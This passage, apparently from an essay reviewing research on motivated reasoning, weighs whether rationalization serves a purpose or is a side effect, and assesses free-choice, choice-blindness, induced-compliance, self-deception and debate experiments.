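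Selection may also have changed the strength of a bias it couldn't remove. Byrnes says that people can weaken the bias by making it less painful to be wrong, or by taking pride in looking for their own mistakes. If a lifetime of learning can do this, evolution could presumably have made people mind bad news less. His account explains why people have some bias but not why they have this much. He allows that the advantage of persuading others probably makes some difference.

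### Replies in defence of usefulness

Some of Wentworth's readers saw benefits in motivated reasoning. One, who thought it mostly bad, wrote that when two options are nearly equal, going back and forth between them is far worse than choosing either. Some unjustified confidence, the reader argued, helps a person commit to one. The reader reported losing much more time to indecision by refusing to reason that way. The example supports Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who think people favour what they have chosen so that they can act. But the benefit comes from settling the question, which a coin toss would also do.

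Another reader described motivated reasoning as a misfire of sense-making. On this view, people usually benefit from assuming that there is a good reason for what others tell them and for what they themselves are doing. The assumption helps them remember the point of their plans and anticipate what others will do. They can easily see afterwards that a whole night of playing Civilization didn't deserve a justification, but they can't easily tell in advance which activities do. So they look for sense in nearly everything, and on the whole they benefit.

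This is a reasonable defence of the general habit, but it doesn't explain the direction of the error. At ten o'clock the player has two things to make sense of, the game in front of him and his intention to go to bed. Going to bed makes sense, and a neutral search would find a reason for it at least as easily as a reason to play on.

A third defence applies to information that people avoid. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a person can't escape a lion by refusing to look at it, but may escape a lecture from a neighbour by avoiding eye contact. People are treated differently depending on what they know and what others know that they know, so looking away would have been useful in social situations for a very long time. The man with the unopened tax letter may be using the same tactic where it doesn't work, since the tax office will fine him anyway.

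### Telling a function from a side effect

If motivated reasoning has a function, people should do it most where it serves that function, whereas if it is a side effect, they should do it wherever the process that produces it operates, even when it only harms them. Suppose the man with the tax letter lives alone and owes a little more each month. He has nobody to convince and no plan to protect. Byrnes and Alexander would expect him to leave the letter closed, while someone who believes in a function has to say he is misapplying a habit that is useful in other situations.

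One such case can't decide between the two accounts, so researchers would have to compare how often people rationalize when it benefits them and when it doesn't. Even that comparison is difficult, because a brain that learns from reward will also learn where bias is rewarded. If the manager who gave her colleagues a false reason for turning down an applicant has suffered for admitting mistakes at work, she will have learned to find self-doubt especially unpleasant there. Byrnes's account then predicts, as the reputational account does, that she will rationalize more in front of her colleagues than at home.

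Cases in which the comfortable belief and the useful belief differ are more informative. Bénabou and Tirole's student, for example, works harder if he doubts himself. If students in his position tend to play down their ability, that supports the view that motivated reasoning has a function, but if they flatter themselves and then stop studying, it is more likely to be a side effect.

The two views also differ on how long people should keep running down the option they rejected. A diner who has ordered the fish can still change her mind, and thinking less of the lamb may stop her from wavering. Once she has eaten, she can no longer change her order, but she can still regret it. If people favour what they chose to help them carry out their plans, she should have less reason to run down the lamb after dinner than before. If they do it because regret is unpleasant, she should continue for as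 long as the thought of the lamb bothers her.

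## Experiments on people who have already made a choice

Researchers have to show that a diner criticizes the lamb she didn't order before they can ask how long she keeps doing it. They need to find out what she thought of both dishes before she ordered, then show that choosing changed her opinion. For more than fifty years, psychologists tried to do this with a design that could produce an apparent change of opinion even when nobody's opinion had changed.

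### The free-choice design and its flaw

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced this "free-choice" design in 1956. He had people rate several products, let them choose between two that they valued about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then had them rate the products again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Festinger's theory of dissonance explains this easily. Someone who takes the toaster gives up everything she liked about the radio and puts up with everything she disliked about the toaster. She feels better about this if she decides that the toaster was much better.

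Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, offered a more mundane explanation, which is that people's ratings are imprecise and their choices reveal something about their preferences that the first ratings missed.

Suppose 100 people each rate both the toaster and the radio 5 out of 10, but half of them really like the toaster at 6 and the radio at 4, and the other half feel the reverse. Any single rating can miss a person's real opinion by a point in either direction, and this time the errors happened to hide the difference. Now 80 of the 100 choose the product they really prefer, and 20 choose the other one because they aren't paying attention. When everyone rates the products again, the errors average out. The chosen product gets an average of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, and the rejected one gets 4.4. The average ratings now differ by 1.2 points, although nobody's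 opinion of either product has changed.

If all 100 people had chosen by tossing a coin, the chosen product would have averaged 5 (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4), and no gap would have appeared. The false effect arises only because people's choices depend on what they already like.

Some researchers added a control group who rated everything twice without choosing. They measured how much the gap grew between the product each person first rated higher and the one rated lower. The control group doesn't solve the problem, because they left out anyone who then chose the lower-rated product, usually about a quarter of those who made a choice. Those people's first ratings were the most likely to be wrong. The control group contains just as many such people, but nobody can identify them, so they stay in and lower the group's average change.

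Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the design will show a change whenever ratings and choices both partly reflect people's preferences and the ratings are imprecise. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) found that the proof is incorrect as stated, though its conclusion holds in a particular case. The flaw is therefore possible but not certain, and researchers need to test for it.

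Chen and Risen tested whether people's rankings of two items move apart even before they choose between them. They asked 80 students to rank 15 art prints and, a little later, to rank them again. Every student also chose between the prints he or she had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. The other half chose after the second ranking, and didn't know while ranking that they would have to choose. The prints they later chose and rejected had already moved apart by an average of 1.75 places. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

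In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would get to keep the print they chose. Those who chose between the rankings moved their prints apart by 1.94 places, and those who chose afterwards by 0.94. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If these figures are taken at face value, choosing seems to have caused about half of the 1.94-place shift, whereas earlier researchers would have attributed all of it to choosing.

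### What is left after the correction

Psychologists have since run many studies that avoid the flaw, often with a control group like Chen and Risen's. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of these studies, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They found no sign that the effect appeared only because researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. The effect is modest but well above zero, so the diner probably does come to think less of the lamb.

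Correcting the statistics doesn't explain why people's preferences change. Someone who has to choose between two prints looks at both again and may notice things she missed. If she then ranks them further apart, she may do so because she knows her own taste better. Chen and Risen's late choosers had no reason to compare those two prints closely before the second ranking, so this kind of learning would appear in their experiment as an effect of choosing. Such learning would be useful, but it would not be rationalization, because she would not be making excuses for her choice.

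Lee and Holyoak (2024) count the effect among coherence shifts, in which people's opinions move into line with a decision. Such a shift can start before the decision. A student who leans slightly towards one print may come to like it more and more while she is deciding, and choose it partly for that reason. This would be a problem for Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who think that people favour an option in order to carry out their decision. If so, people who haven't decided yet should still compare the options fairly.

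### Choices that people only believe they made

Researchers can rule out both the flaw and this sort of learning if they stop people's tastes from influencing their choices. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) did this by tricking people into choosing blindly. They asked 21 people to rate, from 1 to 6, how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday at each of 80 destinations. They then told the participants that the study was about subliminal decisions. Two of the names would appear for two milliseconds, too briefly to see, and participants should press a button for the one they preferred. In fact, the screen showed only strings of symbols. After each press, it displayed two real names, usually ones the person had rated equally, with a star above the one they had supposedly picked.

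When people rated the destinations again, they gave the "chosen" ones higher ratings than before. The average rise was tiny, at most about a tenth of a point, and ratings of the "rejected" destinations didn't change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choices, and ratings did not change reliably. Sharot and colleagues concluded that a choice affects what people like only if they believe they made it themselves.

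Cushman explains such small effects by saying that arbitrary choices aren't informative, but the people in this experiment didn't know that their choices were arbitrary. By his formula, what they should conclude depends on how informative they think a choice is. Suppose a woman is undecided between Greece and Thailand and thinks that her subliminal choices match her real taste 55% of the time. After "choosing" Greece, she should raise her probability that she prefers it from 0.5 to 0.55. If she trusted such choices completely, she should raise it to 1. So his explanation works only if people suspected that their choices meant little. That is plausible, since they had seen nothing, but Cushman would need to measure their confidence to show it.

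The computer's choices fit his account better. A woman learns nothing about her own tastes from them, so she has no reason to revise those tastes. But they also fit dissonance theory, because she has done nothing that clashes with her opinion that the two places are equally good, and self-perception theory, because she hasn't seen herself choose anything. The result mainly counts against simpler explanations, such as that people come to like whatever has a star next to it.

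Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, doubted that the finding would hold with real money at stake, and they also wanted to avoid deceiving anyone. In their experiment, people first chose between two lotteries, one plainly better than the other. One lottery, for example, gave a 32% chance of winning £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some people saw it paired with a lottery that had the same prizes but slightly worse odds, so they chose it. Others saw it paired with a slightly better lottery, so they rejected it. Everyone then chose between this same lottery and a new one with a better chance of a smaller top prize. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the lottery the first time should have been more likely to choose it now than those who had rejected it.

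People who had earlier chosen the target lotteries picked them about as often as people who had earlier rejected them, an average of 6.05 times across eight pairs compared with 6.02. Even in the four hardest pairs, where people were more evenly divided, the two groups never differed by more than three percentage points. Alós-Ferrer and Granic analysed the choices of 586 people and had published their plan before collecting the data. They chose the sample size to detect a small effect, because an earlier meta-analysis of related research had put the average effect at 0.26 standard deviations. Their experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a much smaller one.

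This failure is little evidence against Cushman's theory or Festinger's, since both would predict no change. A person who takes the better of two lotteries has learned nothing about how it compares with a third, and she has given up nothing that she might regret. The experiment does count against the idea that choosing by itself makes things more attractive, and so against any account in which commitment to an option automatically raises its value.

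### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues misled people about what they had just chosen. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most people didn't notice, and explained in some detail why they had preferred a face they had rejected. The researchers named this failure to notice "choice blindness".

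Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, so those reasons can't have produced the original choice. This is about as clear a case of rationalization as an experiment can provide. It supports Bem's claim that people often work out their attitudes from what they seem to have done. Participants may well have had reasons for their original choices, but they didn't consult those reasons closely enough to notice that the face had been swapped.

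In a follow-up, Johansson and colleagues (2013) tested whether the swaps had a lasting effect on people's preferences. They had people choose from the same pairs a second time and then rate each face separately. People were more likely to choose a face they had first rejected, and rated it as more attractive, if the experimenters had handed it to them as their own choice.

The flaw that Chen and Risen found can't explain this result. If someone's first choice reveals what she really likes, she should go on preferring the face she picked, but people's preferences shifted towards the one they had turned down. This is some of the best evidence from choice studies that a mistaken belief about one's own choice can change what one likes.

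This experiment less clearly supports Cushman's theory. The participants learned from an action they had never performed, so no habit or instinct lay behind it, and they learned nothing true. Cushman can reply that people are rarely tricked like this, and that in ordinary life they can trust their beliefs about what they just chose. That reply seems right, because a process that works well on real choices would go wrong in this way when applied to a false one.

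A simpler possibility, however, is that people who have just described what is attractive in a face may like it more because they have spent time looking for its good points. People also tend to like things more because they have seen more of them, which Alós-Ferrer and Granic discuss as a possible source of such effects. Neither explanation requires the change to be useful. Researchers could separate these explanations from Cushman's by asking some people to describe a face's good points without suggesting that they had chosen it.

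### Acting against one's own opinion

In the most famous dissonance experiment, people did something they had reason to regret. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull, repetitive tasks, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next student that the work was enjoyable. When the students later said what they really thought of the tasks, those paid one dollar gave more favourable answers.

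This is the opposite of what we would expect if reward strengthened attitudes. Festinger argued that twenty dollars is a good enough reason to tell a small lie but one dollar isn't, so the badly paid students relieved their discomfort about what they had said by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Bem could explain the result without assuming any discomfort. Hearing someone praise a task for twenty dollars tells us little about the task, since almost anyone would do so for that much, but someone who praises it for one dollar may mean it. Cushman's formula predicts the same result for the same reason.

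Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse instead of varying the payment. They asked students to write an essay supporting a policy that the students opposed, such as higher tuition fees. They reminded some that taking part was voluntary and simply instructed others to begin. Many studies found that those who felt free to refuse moved further towards the view in the essay. Psychologists call this the induced-compliance effect, and the procedure became the standard method for studying dissonance.

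In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, who had only ten people in each condition and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In the replication, students who felt freer to refuse did not differ detectably from those who felt less free. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04.

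Students who had argued for the unwelcome policy opposed it less than those who had written about something neutral. They moved towards the view they had defended whether or not anyone had reminded them that they could refuse to write the essay.

Vaidis and colleagues also pointed out that earlier researchers usually left out students who refused to write the essay or who slipped in arguments for their own side. These students could make up about a fifth of a group. They are likely to have the strongest opinions and be the hardest to persuade, so leaving them out makes the remaining students look more persuadable. This can create a bias similar to the one Chen and Risen had criticized in other experiments, though Chen and Risen had thought induced-compliance experiments avoided it because almost everyone in them complies. Vaidis and colleagues kept everyone in their main analysis, and got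 much the same result when they left these students out.

The Harmon-Joneses objected that the comparison was poor because the students given a plain instruction didn't feel compelled. On a nine-point scale of how free they felt to decline, these students averaged 4.44, near the middle, compared with 6.50 for those the experimenter had reminded they could refuse. If both groups felt fairly free, both may have felt dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that students in nine earlier studies had felt even freer under instruction, yet the researchers had still reported the usual effect. They conceded that consent forms now stress freedom more than they did in the 1980s, which might weaken the comparison.

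Other critics reanalysed the data and found that, among students who wrote the unwelcome essay, those who felt freer changed their minds more. Dissonance theory predicts this, but Sleegers and colleagues point out that strong opinions could also explain it. A student who hates the idea of higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and keep that opinion afterwards.

The older evidence is too weak to outweigh the new result. Sleegers and colleagues list about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind. All but four had fewer than 40 people per condition, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Estimates from groups of 15 or 20 people are so uncertain that researchers will often find either a large effect by luck or no effect, and journals have tended to prefer large effects.

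The failure is a problem for Cushman's account and the reputation account as well as for dissonance theory. On Cushman's account, people adjust their opinions by asking what would make their actions sensible, so they should learn less from an essay that someone told them to write, because the instruction already explains it. On the reputation account, they do it to protect their reputations, so they should feel less need to defend an act they weren't responsible for. Both accounts therefore predict that freedom matters, at least when the difference in freedom is large enough, but the replication gives them no support. Its one clear effect was the difference between writing the unwelcome essay and writing a neutral one. A more ordinary explanation for that effect is that students who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees end up with more of them in mind.

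### People with amnesia, children and monkeys

In 2001, Matthew Lieberman and colleagues tested whether people need to remember a choice in order to justify it by changing their preferences. They ran a version of the free-choice design, using art prints, with people who had amnesia. The patients soon forgot which prints they had chosen, but their rankings still moved in favour of those prints, about as much as the rankings of people with normal memories. Cushman and others have cited this as a sign that the process is automatic and doesn't depend on remembering a choice.

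The experiment came before Chen and Risen's criticism and is especially vulnerable to it. A patient with amnesia still has tastes, and those tastes affect both his choice and his second ranking. In the example of the toaster and the radio, the false gap of 1.2 points would appear even if all 100 people forgot their choice as soon as they had made it. So we would expect the same result even if nobody, with or without amnesia, had rationalized anything. *Shaping Preferences Through Memory* describes a more recent test of the idea that people do need to remember their choices for their preferences to change, in which case older adults would change theirs less. The test had only 33 healthy participants, aged 20 to 75, which is too few to settle the question.

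The same criticism applies to the best-known study of children and monkeys, which Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom published in 2007. They found three stickers that a four-year-old liked equally, and let the child choose between two of them. They then offered the rejected sticker alongside the third. Children chose the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. When the experimenter had given them the first sticker instead of letting them choose, the figure was 53%. The researchers also ran a version with capuchin monkeys, using coloured sweets.

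Egan and colleagues assumed that children who hadn't changed their minds would choose the rejected sticker half the time. Chen and Risen showed that this is wrong with an example about fruit. If someone's liking for an apple, a banana and a cherry differs even slightly, there are six possible orders of preference. Suppose she chooses the apple over the banana. That leaves three orders:

- apple, banana, cherry
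- apple, cherry, banana
- cherry, apple, banana

If a child chooses an apple over a banana, three of the six possible preference orders for apple, banana and cherry fit her choice. She prefers the cherry to the banana in two of those three, so when she then chooses between them, she should pick the banana only a third of the time even if her preferences haven't changed. The children's 37% is close to that. When an experimenter hands her the apple instead, all six orders remain possible, so she should pick the banana half the time, which is close to the 53% observed.

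Egan and colleagues answered this in 2010 with an experiment in which children and monkeys chose without seeing the options. Sharot and colleagues report that the children and monkeys came to prefer what they had chosen, but showed no such preference when the experimenter chose for them. This is much better evidence than the earlier study because their tastes couldn't have guided their choices.

One of the standard laboratory signs of rationalization can evidently appear without any need to persuade others. Monkeys show it, even if having no reasons to give means they can't rationalize. So did the adults in the holiday experiment, who pressed buttons at a computer and had nobody to convince.

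The monkey results fit better with the idea that animals favour what they have chosen so that they can act on the choice. They also fit the by-product view, on which a mind that learns from its own actions may come to like whatever it has just reached for. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also cite Zentall and Singer's finding that pigeons prefer a signal of reward that follows a more unpleasant event. This resembles the way people value things they have suffered for. But Zentall and Singer explain it by contrast, meaning that a reward seems better when it comes after something worse, and this can happen without the pigeon needing to justify its efforts.

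### Do people favour what they chose in order to act on it?

Blind choices show that preferences can change but provide little evidence about what the change is for. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones have tried to find out by changing how ready people are to act. If people favour a chosen option because doing so helps them carry out their decision, they should favour it more when they are thinking about carrying out that decision. In experiments published in 2002, some people who had just made a difficult choice planned how they would act on it, while others thought about something else. Those who made plans then favoured the chosen option more strongly.

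In 2008 the Harmon-Joneses and several colleagues studied activity in the front of the brain, which tends to be stronger on the left than on the right when people are keen to pursue something. They trained some people to reduce this difference by showing them a signal of their own brain activity, and these people then favoured their chosen option less. In a second experiment, a mindset directed towards action increased both the activity on the left and the tendency to favour the chosen option. In 2015 the Harmon-Joneses and Tom Price reported that people rationalize less while lying on their backs, which the researchers associate with being less ready to act.

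These experiments used variants of the free-choice design, and Chen and Risen warn that their criticism extends to studies of what strengthens or weakens the effect. The criticism applies less when researchers randomly assign people to make plans only after everyone has chosen, because the false gap should then be the same in both groups. In the example of the toaster and the radio, the planners and the others would each show a false gap of 1.2 points, and any additional gap among the planners would be real.

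The protection is weaker if the treatment starts before the choice, because it can affect how carefully people choose. Suppose a treatment makes people less attentive, so that only 60% of them choose the product they really prefer. The chosen product then averages 5.2 on the second rating and the rejected one 4.8, so the false gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4. Researchers might conclude that the treatment had reduced rationalization when it had only made people choose less carefully.

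Even a sound result of this kind doesn't show whether favouring what one has chosen serves a purpose. A woman who plans how she will use her new toaster pictures herself enjoying it, and on Byrnes's account, in which people keep hold of pleasant thoughts, that alone could make her like it more. To show that the bias serves a purpose, researchers would have to find that people who favour their choices more are also better at carrying them out. For example, they could let people choose between two exercise programmes, strengthen the bias in half of them, and compare how many in each half are still exercising a few months later.

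*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* describes a study in which people rated holiday destinations, made hypothetical choices between them, and rated them again immediately and two and a half to three years later. The choices still affected the final ratings, and people's original preferences didn't explain the effect.

A bias that existed only to help people carry out decisions would have served little purpose here, because nobody was going to any of these places and after three years there was no decision left to protect. Sharot and colleagues found the change in similarly hypothetical choices, though they also suggest that it keeps people committed to what they have chosen. Perhaps the mind can't tell which choices it will have to act on, and so treats them all alike. It may also have no way to restore an old preference once the new one has served its purpose. Both explanations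 are reasonable, but they make the bias less selective than the theory suggests, and they are equally consistent with a bias that has no purpose.

### Explaining a correct intuition

In most of these experiments, any change of opinion is either a mistake or a matter of taste, so the results can't show that reasons found after a choice are ever good ones. Wim De Neys's research can show this because it uses puzzles with right and wrong answers, such as the bat-and-ball problem.

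De Neys and Bence Bago asked for two answers to the puzzle. People had to give the first within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little chance to work anything out. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Most people whose second answer was right had also got the first right. When they had to explain a correct first answer, many could say only that they had guessed or that it felt right, but after thinking it over they could usually explain it properly.

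This supports part of Cushman's theory. These people had useful information that they couldn't put into words, and they made it explicit by looking for reasons. Someone who can explain why the ball costs five cents should find it easier to solve a version of the problem with different objects and prices.

But people who answer correctly at once have most likely done so much arithmetic that they no longer need to think about it, so the information probably came from their own past reasoning rather than from instinct or custom. That reasoning became a habit at school, and by explaining the answer they recover what they once knew. Berthelette and Kalbach similarly argued that a good habit contains nothing new to its owner.

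The result also fits Mercier and Sperber's account, since someone who is sure of the answer but can't say why will have trouble convincing a friend who thinks it is ten cents. As they would also expect, most people who first gave the wrong answer of ten cents kept it when given plenty of time. They had as much opportunity to reflect as the others, but they tended to use it to support the answer they already had.

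## Experiments and field studies on arguing and self-persuasion

People who answer "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball problem usually find their own reasons good enough, but they might be more critical of the same reasons if someone else offered them. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by giving people their own arguments and saying that a stranger had written them.

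### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Researchers asked 237 people in the United States to solve five short logic problems online and explain their answers. Each participant then saw the problems again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their mind. On one problem, the researchers swapped the two answers. A participant who had chosen A, for example, read that they had chosen B, and that someone else had chosen A and given the explanation that the participant had actually written.

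When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument and kept an answer they had never given. They were more likely to reject a bad argument than a good one. 66% of those whose original answer was wrong rejected their argument, compared with 41% of those whose original answer was right. The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 62%.

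The researchers ran a second experiment, with 174 people, to check whether people had done better simply because they were seeing the problem again. They asked for a quick answer first and then for a justification, and let people change the answer while justifying it. Few did, and they abandoned right answers (13%) about as often as wrong ones (17%). They improved only at the next stage, when those who did not notice the switch rejected 58% of their own arguments.

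The switch disguised who had written the argument, but it also gave people a rival answer that they believed was theirs. People who rejected their original argument may have been examining it more strictly, or they may just have been defending the answer credited to them. The 41% who turned down a correct answer in favour of a wrong one suggest that some people were defending the credited answer. This fits poorly with Mercier and Sperber's theory, which, as Dogramaci describes it, needs listeners to be unbiased. When people's original answer was wrong, the researchers credited them with the right one, and they may have recognised it as right without finding any flaw in their old argument. Researchers could check this by showing people their own arguments as a stranger's without crediting them with another answer.

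Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also suggests that the people who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention, since those who noticed it tended to have done well on the problems. But people rejected good and bad arguments at different rates, which inattention alone would not explain.

Trouche and colleagues connect their result with an older finding that people let weak arguments pass when they agree with the conclusion, even if someone else wrote them. So people may be lenient toward their own arguments because they agree with them, not because they produced them. Mercier and Sperber can accept this, since a listener who already agrees has little to lose from a bad argument. But Byrnes's by-product account predicts the same pattern, since finding a flaw in an argument is unpleasant only if one believes its conclusion.

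Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment, which is closer to the case of the woman who warned her neighbour about the well. People read equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted a great deal, and their trust in the source did not seem to affect how they judged the arguments. If that holds up, a good argument can persuade someone who does not trust the speaker.

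### Why groups solve logic problems

The Wason selection task is a well-known puzzle that uses four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel always has an even number on the back. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

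People solve this puzzle much more often when they discuss it in a group than when they work alone. Suppose that one person in five can solve it alone, and that groups have five members. If each group voted, the right answer would win a majority in only about 6% of them. If one member who sees the answer can always convince the other four, 67% of groups will get it right. A large improvement therefore means that people will give up a popular answer when one member explains why it is wrong.

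This is good evidence that people can recognise a sound argument, but not that they produce better arguments in a group, because every correct answer in this example comes from someone who would have found it alone. Also, anyone can check the answer to a logic problem once they hear the explanation. A group of Dana's friends might be much less help to her, because her excuses for keeping the $20 can't be checked that way.

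### Convincing oneself first

If von Hippel and Trivers are right that sincere speakers persuade better, people who learn that they will profit from persuading others should start to believe their own case. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. Half the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face interviews, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half, who would later play the employers, did not know this yet.

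Everyone then privately estimated their own chance of being in the top two, and could earn money for accuracy. Since exactly half of them were in the top two, an accurate group would have averaged 50%. Those who knew nothing about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to be interviewed averaged 62.0%. The difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when one unusually pessimistic person was left out. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, with averages of 60.8% for those who expected interviews and 54.4% for those who didn't. Across both experiments the effect was about 0.31 standard deviations.

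The researchers tested whether confidence helps by changing it without changing anything else. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a coloured ball drawn at random by a computer. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of a black ball and the others had a 25% chance, so a black ball suggested a top-two place but did not prove it. This made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. In the interview, contestants could only state how likely they thought it was that they had come in the top two. Employers rated those who had seen a black ball 5.7 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100, after allowing for whether they were in the top two.

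Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's rating by about 0.32 points. Some of this effect remained after they controlled for the number the contestant stated, so employers were apparently also responding to the contestant's manner. This is strong evidence that sincere confidence persuades people. But the benefit in this experiment was small, because the prospect of an interview raised confidence by 4.2 points, which at that rate would add only about 1.3 points to a contestant's rating.

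Von Hippel and Trivers's argument also implies that sincerity should matter more when listeners are good at spotting liars. In a third of the sessions, employers took a three-minute lesson on signs of lying. By chance, very few contestants in those sessions got misleading feedback, so the researchers couldn't separate the effects of confidence and ability. Taken at face value, the results went against the prediction, because these employers recognised ability and contestants gained nothing from being confident.

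### Choosing what to find out

People can also persuade themselves by stopping their search for evidence when they like what they have found. *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) reports an experiment, also described in Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, in which 306 online participants watched videos of a man called Mark and then wrote about him. Some would earn a bonus for making Mark seem likeable, some for making him seem unlikeable, and others for conveying whatever impression they had formed. In some versions, Mark returned a wallet and recycled before he punched a friend. In others, the bad behaviour came first. Participants could stop watching at any time.

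Participants who wanted to make Mark seem likeable stopped gathering information sooner if his good behaviour came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing. The researchers took this as support for each step in Trivers's theory, in which people gather biased information, convince themselves, and so convince others.

The last step is the weakest. Someone who stops watching before the punch will like Mark more, but she will also have only nice things to write about. Her essay may be convincing because of what she knows rather than because she believes it. The readers also couldn't see or hear her, so she didn't need to hide any nervousness, although hiding it is one of the main benefits that von Hippel and Trivers claim for self-deception.

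Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found in *Strategically delusional* that people overestimated their test scores more when they expected to have to convince others in writing that they had done well. When they could choose their feedback, they searched in ways likely to bring good news, and their extra confidence made them more persuasive.

### Debaters and law students

These experiments used invented tasks and small sums of money, whereas competitive debaters argue about real issues, practise for years and badly want to win. Organisers assign their sides at random, so researchers can tell whether arguing for a position changes people's opinions or people just argue for what they already think.

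Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their topic and side. Just before speaking, they judged how likely relevant factual statements were to be true. In a debate on whether to regret free movement within the European Union, for example, one question was whether more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey had thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good. They also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same topic in other rooms. Accurate answers could earn them money.

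On average, debaters arguing for a proposal thought the factual claims that favoured it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win in the other rooms. These effects are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The debaters could also divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic, but the effect on this choice before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. Debaters whose politics favoured the proposal differed from the rest by only 4.6 points on the factual claims, so spending fifteen minutes preparing a randomly chosen side affected these beliefs more than political opinions did. However, most of these debaters leaned left, which probably made the political difference smaller.

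After an hour of debate, debaters could list more arguments for the other side, but the gap between the two sides' factual beliefs was still about 5 points, and most of it remained the next day. Offering €50 instead of €5 for accuracy made no clear difference. The effect on factual beliefs was about half the usual size among more experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident about their side.

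The effects on the debaters are much smaller than in most laboratory studies, which Schwardmann and colleagues say averaged 0.87 standard deviations. They suggest that journals may have favoured large effects and that experimenters may have picked topics on which people were easy to sway. That average includes a 1995 study by Linda Babcock and colleagues, in which 94 people negotiated a settlement in an invented lawsuit. People who knew which side they were on before they read the case disagreed more about what was fair than people who found out afterwards. The original effects were 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations, but when Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment, they found 0.65 and 0.39. Soldà and colleagues' experiment, with 600 online workers, found an effect of only 0.11, so the debaters' results are not unusual among the larger studies.

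Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, found a bigger gap among 391 law students who had argued a real insider-trading case in class. More than half of those assigned to the government's side predicted that it would win in the Supreme Court, compared with fewer than 20% of those assigned to the defendant. Students who had played judges came in between. Most of the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Spamann reminded a random half of the students in two of the classes that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this had no detectable effect.

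### Does believing it help?

The debating competitions offer a direct test of whether conviction wins arguments, because expert judges score every speaker. Speakers who believed more strongly in their own side scored slightly higher. This held even for beliefs reported before they knew the topic, so good preparation making speakers both more convinced and more persuasive can't be the whole explanation. But the estimated gain was tiny, about 0.03 for each standard deviation of belief, and was not statistically significant at the usual level. Speakers who already believe the facts that favour their side may also find it easier to think of arguments for it, whether or not they sound more sincere.

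Law students showed the opposite pattern. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied mock appeals at four American law schools that had assigned students to sides more or less at random. Most students came to think the law favoured their own side, and the most overconfident got lower marks for advocacy from their writing instructors. Overconfidence may not have caused the lower marks, since weaker students may have failed to see the problems with their case. But a lawyer who can't see the best objection will plausibly be unprepared when a judge raises it.

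Believing one's own case can also make it harder to reach an agreement. In Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiment, the two sides' biased views led negotiations to break down. A plaintiff who sincerely thinks she deserves $80,000 may argue well for it but turn down a fair offer of $50,000 and end up with nothing.

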